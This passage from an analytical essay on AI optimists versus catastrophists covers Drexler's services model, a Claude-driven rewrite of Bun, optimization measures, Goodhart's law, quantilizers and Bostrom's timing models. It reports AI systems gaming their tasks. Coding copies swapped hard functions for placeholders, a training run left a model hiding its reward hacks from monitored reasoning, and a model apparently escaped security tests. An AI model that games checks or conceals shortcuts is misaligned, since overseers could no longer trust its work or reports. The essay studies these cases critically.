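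AI can also misdescribe people whose circumstances are unusual. Suppose an office handles 980 routine benefit claims and 20 unusual ones. One model gets 96% of the routine claims right but only 10% of the unusual ones. Another gets 94% of the routine claims and 90% of the unusual ones right. The first makes about 57 mistakes and the second about 61, so an office that looks only at the total number of mistakes will choose the first model, which gets 18 of the 20 unusual claims wrong. A clerk who saw an unusual claim might rethink the rule, but a model may apply the patterns it has learned with complete confidence.

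Farrell and Shalizi say that every statistical model makes this kind of trade-off, including any descended from today's AI. Even if they are right, we can infer little about how badly a future model will do on unusual cases, since a better model could beat both of these models on both kinds of claim. Farrell and colleagues also expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that expectation, although a proof is easier to check than a claim for benefits.

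The last question is which institutions will adapt. Societies eventually developed libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. People had to work for all of these protections, and some took a long time. Optimists and catastrophists seldom discuss such matters, because questions like who owns the infrastructure hardly matter if AI is about to make everyone rich or kill them.

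### Many services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the picture of AI as a separate being but still expects superintelligence. He wrote his critique from inside the same community, while working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he had earlier popularized the molecular nanotechnology that alarmed the young Yudkowsky. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), he accepts that AI will automate AI research and that the process could speed up dramatically, but he denies that the result has to be an agent.

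Drexler's example is translation. A translator that knew far more than any human about history, chemistry and psychology would produce better translations, but it would still take in one text, put out another, and then stop. Its knowledge wouldn't give it plans for the future. Drexler thinks a large collection of such services could do everything people hope a superintelligence would do, including developing new services, so AI would improve AI without any single machine improving itself.

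Drexler also lists what he calls "tacitly biological assumptions" in studies of advanced AI. Researchers often assumed that an AI would:

- exist as an individual
- learn from its own experience
- develop by modifying itself
- exist continuously
- pursue goals out in the world

All of this is true of animals but need not be true of software. A company can train a model on other people's experience, run a thousand copies for an afternoon and then shut them down. Fleck thought members of a thought collective hardly ever notice premises like these. Drexler did notice them, so either he is a rare exception or his engineering background gave him a second thought style to compare with the first.

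In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares his proposal to the way people built the spacecraft that reached the Moon, a project that no single person understood or controlled in full. Under his proposal, several AI models would propose competing plans and others would criticize them. People would choose a plan, specialized systems would carry out its parts within fixed budgets, and other systems would watch for problems. He thinks this would also make it hard for the AI systems to collude, because many of them would be assigned to find fault with the others.

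A person can expect superintelligence, and look forward to what it might bring, without expecting a new being. Drexler doesn't think hospitals and regulators would necessarily slow it down, since he expects AI to bypass organizations that are too inflexible. It is less clear whether he wants superintelligence sooner. But his proposal suggests that optimists need the premise that superintelligence would be a new being less than they appear to.

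In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler said that agents "are not central, they are products". He concedes that somebody could build a dangerous agent out of services, and that one might emerge from them unintentionally, much as evolution produced humans from simpler animals. He also agrees that a machine with unlimited goals would have reasons to seize resources. He thinks nobody needs to build such a machine, though someone might do so anyway.

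### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that developers use to run and test their software. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The AI took eleven days and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner has an interest in how the project is seen, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI.

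Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate from one language to the other, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy would write the new code, two would look for mistakes, and another would fix them. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Within about two minutes, the copies were interfering with each other's work. Later, when Sumner wanted all the parts to compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions each time. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the agents correcting errors by themselves from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks.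 Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's programming tool has used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed".

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model is a kind of library catalogue. Sumner could not have checked the work line by line, because the change added about a million lines, and reading one line per second without sleeping would have taken more than eleven days. But Sumner spent most of the eleven days monitoring the process, reading outputs and changing instructions. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

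The job also suited AI unusually well. Gergely thinks it depended on a motivated engineer who knew the program and on extremely thorough tests. Those tests recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do, so Farrell and colleagues could fairly say the AI was reorganizing what people already knew.

Sumner says the writers were separated from the reviewers because the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", as a human author would. Companies and scientific journals also have somebody else check the work. Sumner thought of each copy as an agent with its own interest, and so organized the copies into a small bureaucracy.

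### Future machines and present companies

Some critics object to picturing AI as a separate being mainly because of the political effects. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O’Sullivan accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Farrell and colleagues say "boomers" and "doomers" have both promoted a story that distracts from the problems AI already causes. According to The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Gebru and Torres deny that aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would be a safeguard. If they are right, most people could still end up living under other people's values even if the alignment problem were solved.

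Farrell and Shalizi give the most concrete example. After Trump's re-election in 2024, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person answered that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway. As 2026 ends, even the AI Futures Project expects AI of that kind to arrive later. Farrell and Shalizi admit that the cuts had many causes, and one conversation can't show how much this belief contributed. But it does show that a forecast about future machines can affect people's jobs long before the machines exist.

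Whether people see AI as a separate being or a social technology can also affect the law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to distribute power and make society more resilient. For instance, if a government allowed only a few supervised companies to develop advanced AI, it could watch for dangerous systems more easily, but people would find it harder to avoid a company that was causing harm.

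The claim about distraction is harder to defend. In 2026, fear of future machines led people to make demands of existing companies, such as outside evaluators in their offices. O'Sullivan could reply that Amodei, who runs one of those companies, made that demand and would gain from being seen as a responsible guardian. But that reply doesn't work for the November statement against Anthropic, or for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop altogether.

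People can accept the political critique and still think that AI is powerful. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, also complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks. But Carvalho is most interested in the risk that human-level AI will concentrate the world's wealth in very few hands and break democratic institutions.

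### Markets, corporations and other monsters

The view that AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy isn't very reassuring. Shalizi wrote in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution, and that it left us with vast systems that constantly expand and treat people as disposable. Programmable Mutter compares these systems to the "shoggoths" in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, shapeless servants that rebel against their masters.

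A social technology such as a bureaucracy can kill people even though it has no desires. Under Mao, China's provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, and the central government took grain based on those figures. Farrell and Shalizi cite an estimate that more than 30 million people starved to death. A catastrophist could use the same example to argue that if people can lose control of a system made of people, they can presumably lose control of one made of machines.

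One important difference between a bureaucracy and AI is that a bureaucracy can't act unless its employees cooperate. They can delay, leak documents or quietly make an exception for someone the rules didn't foresee. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who shortly afterwards became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, on what happens when AI agents do the work instead: chief executives will say "jump", and up to millions of agents will answer "how high?" Ball noted that this technology was coming just as Republicans were arguing for a president with undivided control of the executive branch.

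Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will be so obedient. They expect officials to manipulate the material it reads, as Chinese officials already manipulate economic statistics to please their superiors. If Ball is right, though, AI agents would remove the main reason institutions have depended on people, which is much the same worry held by catastrophists who fear a gradual loss of control.

Both camps have considered the comparison between AI and institutions. Andreessen and the founders of e/acc count markets as a form of intelligence. The economist Glen Weyl goes further. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted firms and nations as collective intelligences, but he kept the word "superintelligence" for systems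 that vastly outperform anything that exists now, which excludes today's firms by definition.

Yudkowsky has argued that corporations aren't superintelligences because human abilities still limit what they can do. A thousand ordinary chess players who voted on every move would probably lose to Kasparov. But a large organization can build a spacecraft, which no individual could do. Whether a corporation counts as superhuman therefore depends on the task, as it does with AI.

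### One break-in, two explanations

The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests show how much the two descriptions conflict. Treating Claude Mythos 5 as an agent helps predict its next action. Explaining how a test ended up on the open internet requires looking at the company that set it up, and answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other.

The descriptions do, however, contradict each other on whether language models are or could become agents. Farrell and colleagues wrote that enlarging the models alone wouldn't turn them into agents, and that they were no more like agents than "library card catalogs or the Web". In August 2025 Farrell cited as support that "even Sam Altman" had begun to play down AGI, in a passage that New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) reproduces. Thirteen months later, Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Altman's opinions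 are poor evidence either way. Stronger evidence against the comparison is that a model has looked for a phone number so that it could open an email account, which a library catalogue can't do. Farrell and colleagues could answer that companies got this behavior by training models on tasks, and not just by making them larger. That answer would defend their prediction about size, but the comparison with a catalogue would still be wrong.

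They had allowed that artificial agents might one day be possible, so they can accept the new evidence and keep the rest of their view. A language model can be an agent and still contain other people's writing, misjudge unusual claims and make its owners rich.

Fleck might have said that the active element here is where people draw the boundary around "the AI". They can draw it around one copy of Claude working on Bun, which seems to want its code accepted, or around the whole project, which includes 64 copies, a set of tests and an Anthropic employee in charge. Both descriptions are accurate, but a court would have to choose between them if the new code did serious damage, because Anthropic can pay compensation and Claude can't.

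## Optimization as the pattern of everything

Both camps tend to describe an AI, wherever they draw its boundary, as an *optimizer*, something that searches possibilities for the one that scores highest on some measure. They describe much else the same way. On this view, evolution is a search for organisms that leave many descendants, a market is a search for profitable ways to make shoes, training is a search for settings that reduce an AI's errors, and thinking is a search for a good plan. If these are all one kind of process, the strongest search should beat the others, and superintelligence would be the strongest yet.

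### Ten bits

Yudkowsky gave the idea a unit in October 2008. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* is to list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much an agent wants them, and count those at least as good as the one it got. The smaller their share of the total, the more *optimization power* the agent has exerted:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

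Suppose a burglar opens a safe that has 1,024 possible combinations, only one of which works. Since 1,024 is two to the tenth power, the burglar has exerted ten bits of optimization. If two combinations worked, it would be nine bits, because each additional bit halves the number of combinations that work.

The measure gives the same ten bits to a burglar who tries every combination as to one who finds the right one by listening to the lock. Readers of the essay complained that it ignores the number of trials, and one asked how it differs from wealth and power, which also make unlikely things happen. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits, and elsewhere suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

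The number also depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the burglar knows the owner used a birthday, only 366 combinations remain, and opening the same safe takes about 8.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several measures and discusses whether one scale could work everywhere, as bits do for information. Such a scale requires assuming default probabilities for what would happen if nobody optimized, and these are very hard to specify for a civilization, though easy for a safe.

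Yudkowsky's own conditions for using the concept are stricter than the premise, and many things would fail them. He wrote that nobody needs to say a coin wants to land heads if it always lands heads, and that calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if it makes the future easier to predict.

### E/acc's physics

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, e/acc founders Verdon and bayeslord claim that a process called *dissipative adaptation* makes futures more likely when matter in them captures more *free energy* (energy that can still do work) and converts it to entropy. They see evolution as a special case, because organisms that copy themselves use up energy faster. In their view, intelligence helps organisms find more energy, and companies and states do the same on a larger scale. The founders conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter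 civilizations.

They also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result from biology which implies that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They infer that regulation slows progress by making everyone more alike. But a varied population adapts faster only because its less fit members leave fewer descendants. We can tolerate some shoe companies failing, but there is only one human civilization, so if an experiment destroyed it, no others would be left to select from.

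The physics comes from Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles that something outside keeps supplying with energy, and compare two states it might reach, here called A and B. Slightly simplified, their result is:

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta S + \Delta R + \Delta \Psi - \Delta \Phi$$

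Each Δ is A's value minus B's. S is larger when more microscopic arrangements of the particles count as that state. R is the logarithm of the probability that the process would run backwards. R is low when energy barriers are high, since they slow movement in both directions. Ψ is the average heat given off during the process, and Φ accounts for how much that heat fluctuates.

If everything else is equal, the state whose formation gives off more heat is more likely. E/acc relies on the heat term, but everything else is seldom equal. Suppose forming A gives off 5 more units of heat than forming B, but barriers make A's R 8 lower than B's. If S and Φ are the same for both, the right side is −3, and A is about one-twentieth as likely as B.

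Perunov and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that the raw equation could be useful, including that anyone who knew enough to calculate R might as well simulate the particles. They partly avoid this problem by considering only likely paths, and then argue for a general tendency towards states that form by reliably absorbing and giving off energy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea still somewhat controversial. The physics guarantees that a path that absorbs energy is likelier than the same path in reverse, but not that it is likelier than a completely different path.

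England's group later found something close to the opposite of what e/acc's argument requires. In *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs*, Kedia, Pan and colleagues (2019) simulated networks of 20 particles joined by 50 springs, each of which could rest at either of two lengths. They shook the networks rhythmically. When the shaking was moderately strong, a network that absorbed a lot of energy tended to jump to another arrangement, until it settled in one that absorbed unusually little. When Kedia and colleagues swapped the rhythms between networks, absorption went up, so each network had adapted to its own rhythm.

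This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because a network can absorb plenty of energy before it reaches a quiet state. But anyone who took the springs as a guide to the will of the universe would conclude that civilization should settle down and use less energy.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does bare soil, so heat production is no reason to expect a tree. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does and has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, since as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it supplies it with energy. Most of its entropy belongs to the horizon of the observable universe. Black holes are a distant second, and throwing a thriving civilization into one would produce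 more entropy than the civilization would by continuing to thrive.

E/acc's founders could reply that they want energy converted to "utility", a word they also use, and not just to entropy. That aim is more attractive, but utility doesn't appear in England's equation, so they can't claim that the physics favors it.

### From is to ought

Even if physics did predict ever-larger civilizations, that wouldn't mean anyone should help them grow. One reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The LessWrong essay points out that people thrown from an airplane don't get to choose whether to obey gravity. Urging people to accelerate makes sense only if they can choose whether to do so, in which case the tendency can't be all that strong.

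The two camps disagree about whether facts alone can establish what we ought to value. Catastrophists side with Hume, who held that they can't, when they defend the orthogonality thesis. The e/acc argument from thermodynamics works only if Hume was wrong.

The same physics can support a gloomier view. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, agrees that living things maximize entropy within limits set by their structure, and thinks this explains why they want anything. But Kiefer argues that ordinary computers suppress the random physical fluctuations that organisms exploit, so their software has no real desires. Kiefer writes that a takeover by AI without genuine feeling would be "an unmitigated disaster for life". Verdon and bayeslord had dismissed that worry because they expected unconscious minds to lose.

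### High scores and large errors

Optimists can trust optimization without the argument from physics. Andreessen trusts markets because a company that wants a profit usually has to make something people will pay for. That makes profit a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and stronger competition should bring more of both. Catastrophists worry that the proxy will increase without people getting more of what they want. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control.

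A small calculation shows when each camp is right. Let every option have a true value V and a proxy score X, which is the true value plus an error. Suppose that values and errors are independent, that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

$$E[V \mid X = x] = \frac{x}{2}$$

The errors vary as much as the values do, so on average half of a high score is error, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2. Searching more options still tends to find better ones. The best-scoring of 10 options is worth about 1.1 on average, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7.

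Now suppose one option in a thousand has a fault that adds 100 to its score without changing its value. The errors now have a *heavier tail*, meaning very large errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring option.

| Options searched | True value without faults | True value with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
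| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

If about ten of 10,000 options have a fault that inflates their scores, someone who searches all 10,000 does no better than someone who searches ten. The winner scores over 100 but is only the best of the faulty options. If there is always a larger error left to find, the winner's true value can fall to that of an option picked at random.

So the camps could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the errors. In a market, companies discover many of their faults because they lose money when, for example, customers return shoes that fall apart. Optimists expect something similar to happen with AI. Catastrophists answer that people can correct only the faults they notice and survive. The camps can't settle this by calculation, because they would have to find out what the errors are like in practice.

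### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Google had a chance to do so by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in training they sometimes *reward hack*, earning a good score through a shortcut that doesn't do what the developers wanted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

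During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks in which the model didn't mention its shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that more than half the problem was gone, even though it was getting worse.

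In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty was probably the cause. But this was one small run, and signs of hacking are only a proxy for hacking. Training reinforced whatever avoided the penalty, and not mentioning a shortcut avoided it as well as not taking one did, so the result doesn't show that the model wanted to hide anything.

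This is good evidence for the catastrophists' fear that an AI will learn the proxy instead of what people wanted. But an optimist can fairly point out that Google's researchers caught the problem because they could check the solutions as well as the reasoning.

### Settling for enough

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon doubted that people search for the highest value. In the 1950s he proposed that they *satisfice*, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. A woman selling her house might decide that £300,000 is enough and accept the first offer of at least that much, since she can't know what next month's buyers would pay. She raises her figure if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

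Some economists replied to Simon that someone who settles for a good-enough option is still optimizing, once we count what she would lose by waiting. But to work out the best moment to stop, she would need to know what she would find by carrying on, and she could only learn that by searching further. Simon's account describes people better, but it is less useful as a safeguard for AI, because a machine told to get enough coffee could still seize a plantation to do it. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might go on counting them forever, since it could never be completely certain it had finished.

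The political scientist James C. Scott was more interested in what a measure leaves out. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how German foresters in the late eighteenth century began replacing mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce to get as much timber as possible. The first planting did very well. Within two or three generations of trees, yields had fallen by 20 to 30%, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. They had left the undergrowth out of their calculations because they didn't know it mattered.

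Scott put more trust in the practical knowledge of people who work in a particular place. His example is the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A calendar date would have been simpler, but wrong whenever spring came late.

Verdon and bayeslord would partly agree, since they also think that planners rely on crude models. But Scott thought large-scale capitalism simplifies the world as much as states do, whenever that is profitable, and a timber company might well have planted the same spruce. His argument is weaker against a machine trained on text about the squirrel's ear, as language models presumably are, though such a machine would still lack whatever the farmers never told anyone.

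In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from around the fourth and third centuries BCE, a carpenter walks past an enormous old tree because its wood is no good for boats or coffins. That night the tree appears to him in a dream and tells him that it grew so old because it was useless. Being useless would not have protected it from the German foresters, who would have replaced it with spruce.

The book's ideal is *wuwei*, or unforced action. Its best-known example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox for a lord. An ordinary cook hacks at the bones and needs a new knife every month. Ding has used the same one for nineteen years, because he guides the blade through the gaps between the joints and slows down when he reaches a difficult place. Yudkowsky could reply that a knife still sharp after nineteen years is a very improbable outcome, so Ding must have exerted many bits of optimization. That may be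 true, but it explains little about how Ding works. He isn't maximizing the life of the blade, because a cook who wanted to do that would never carve anything.

### Living without one objective

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the search for a single measure of what humanity wants. They think much of the alignment field relies on an often unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the belief that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They prefer to assume that people will keep disagreeing, and to ask how people can live together anyway. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise already make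 this possible without bringing anyone's values closer together.

They recommend giving AI systems more information about their surroundings, letting communities shape the systems they use, updating those systems continually from people's reactions, and dividing authority among many bodies. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one for technical support. A single system that had to suit everyone would be bland, however capable.

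Leibo and colleagues don't assume that people will converge on questions of fact, so they would not have been surprised that the forecasters who argued about extinction for eight weeks barely changed their views. Their proposal is weakest against an AI strong enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback. They answer that people should design feedback that gets stronger when something tries to manipulate it, but nobody knows how to do that. They also accept that advanced AI may seek power, and see the main danger as any one person, group or machine gathering too much of it. A catastrophist could agree with nearly all of this without becoming less afraid.

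### Optimizing less on purpose

Some doubts about maximizing came from Yudkowsky's own institute, where the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. It starts from the actions people would ordinarily take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. No action becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most a hundred times that of ordinary behavior. In Yudkowsky's terms, the designer decides in advance roughly how many bits of optimization the machine may use.

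With 10,000 options and the faults from the table, the top 1% contains 100 options, about ten of them faulty. The quantilizer, which picks at random from these 100, gets about 1.7 on average, compared with 1.1 for the highest scorer. Without faults, the quantilizer gets about 1.9 and the highest scorer 2.7. So the quantilizer does worse than the highest scorer when the proxy is good, and better when the proxy has a serious flaw. But even a small risk of disaster may be too large when multiplied by a hundred. And a machine that copies the better ordinary behavior is unlikely to cure cancer unless people were already close to doing so.

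The usual reply is that a company whose AI stops at good enough will lose to one whose AI keeps going. Optimists tend to say this with satisfaction and catastrophists with despair. Anthropic provided some evidence for it by dropping the exercises in giving up that seemed to make Claude lazy.

Competitors can often survive without maximizing anything. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a company needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones. Perunov and colleagues observe that blue whales and phytoplankton flourish in the same ocean, and that it is meaningless to ask which is fitter. Restraint is most dangerous when the winner takes everything. Both camps often expect superintelligence to lead to a winner-take-all outcome because of their beliefs about self-improvement and power. The claim that everything is optimization gives them no further reason to expect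 it.

Even in a race, the company with the better product loses only if its customers can't tell it's better. If buyers see the scores but not the values, the company that picked the option worth 1.7 will lose to the one that picked a higher-scoring option worth 1.1. People who choose an AI by its test results also see only the scores.

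## Value as something to be added up

The calculation with the faulty options assigned a number, V, to the thing a proxy stands in for. Some people in both camps treat everything worth having as a number. They assume that the value of a life is a quantity, that these quantities can be added up across all people and all centuries, and that a civilization with more stars would have a larger total. The denial test suggested that optimists need this premise more than catastrophists do. But Nick Bostrom, who worked out the sum in most detail, has produced versions that support each camp.

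### Lives lost per second

Eleven years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what it costs to put off settling space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could live there at once is therefore:

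$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives a second. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure should be closer to 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference is unlikely to change anyone's mind. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also gives a count for biological humans alone, at ten billion per star, which still comes to about thirty trillion lives a second.

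Anyone who wants the largest total seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, but Bostrom concluded that they should be careful. Let p be the probability that people ever settle the supercluster, v the value they would produce there each year, T the number of years for which the stars will last, and d the delay before they start. The expected total is:

$$p\,v\,(T - d)$$

Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.01vT, while a delay of d years loses at most vd. If T is a billion years, the extra percentage point makes up for a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" holds.

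The value per year, v, appears in both the gain and the loss, so it cancels. The 10³⁸ lives that made the paper famous therefore have no effect on the choice between speed and safety. If the supercluster had room for only a thousand people, a percentage point of safety would still be worth a delay of ten million years. The number of lives matters when someone compares settling space with other good causes, such as buying mosquito nets.

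The advice depends far more on counting every year equally. If benefits count for 3% less with each year that passes, as economists often assume, a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only about four months. Most utilitarians reject such discounting in ethics because it makes a person's suffering matter less just because it happens later.

Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost by settling space late. Its meaning has since shifted, much as Fleck thought the meanings of phrases do. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page from the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use the phrase in arguments about the far future now typically mean the value lost by never settling space, or by settling it badly.

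### Counting only the people alive today

The 2003 paper already included an argument for going back to "hurry". If our duties are mainly to people who exist now, extinction would be terrible because it would kill them, and the billions of years left unused wouldn't matter. Speed would matter a great deal, because most of these people will otherwise die before the benefits arrive. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the 2014 book, records the same point in that book.

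Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works this out at length. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. A superintelligence that cured ageing could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is x, launching it raises life expectancy when:

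$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure depends on the assumption about ageing.

People might also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If p₀ is the risk at the start, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is:

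$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r} \ln \frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}$$

When the formula gives a negative number, waiting doesn't pay. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1400, the best waits are:

| Risk at the start | 1% of the risk removed each year | 10% removed each year | 50% removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
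| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it progresses very quickly. Bostrom also considers models in which people are averse to risking their lives, or in which researchers learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. These models often support what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely.

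Under the 2003 sum, people should wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk, but under the 2026 model they should wait only about five months. In that model, removing a percentage point of risk adds 14 years to the average person's expected life. A year's delay shortens it by about 34 years, because one person in forty dies during that year and loses 1,400 years of life.

But one in forty would mean about 200 million deaths a year, far more than the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. His model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, whereas most people have little chance of dying until they are old. It therefore matches the average lifespan but overstates deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay. With the real death rate, a percentage point of safety would justify about a year and a half of delay.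 A risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting roughly ten years rather than eight months. His later models start from the same death rate, so they probably make people too impatient as well.

The comparison with surgery is also weak because a surgical patient can refuse. With AI, a few companies would be taking the risk for eight billion people, including healthy children who have time to wait for a safer version. In Bostrom's simplest model everyone shares the same fate, but in a footnote he allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die. An AI that was certain to kill 97 people in every hundred and gave the other three 1,400 years each would then pass the test, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and he writes that his models don't by themselves support any policy, but he heads two of his tables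 "Acceptable AI-risk".

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, though by Bostrom's reckoning someone his age should want superintelligence sooner than most people. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote it loosely as a case for speed. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it might be one part of a more complex view. He has therefore put off redoing his 2003 calculation without withdrawing it.

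### Stars that shine on nobody

*Astronomical Waste* opens with suns heating empty rooms and unused energy disappearing into black holes. E/acc's founders also see unused energy as a waste. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they want civilization to extract free energy and convert it into utility "at grander and grander scales", and point out that most of this energy lies beyond our solar system.

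They never do this calculation. If they accepted Bostrom's 2003 figures, they would have to slow down for even a tiny improvement in safety. They can't easily avoid this conclusion by counting only people alive today, since they feel no particular allegiance to biological life. They conclude "hurry" because they use a different value for p. They expect conscious machines to spread through the universe whether or not humans survive, so an AI that replaced us would leave the total about as large as before. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk allows for this, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans. To reject this argument, a catastrophist has to argue that such machines would produce little of value, or that a larger total wouldn't make up for killing us.

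Yudkowsky's remark about colonizing the galaxies shows that he shares the ambition. Samuel reports in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence could help humanity move to another solar system before the sun dies. Because that is about five billion years away, he may be willing to wait. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a ban of unlimited length but seem to want superintelligence eventually, once genetically engineered geniuses have helped the world prepare for it.

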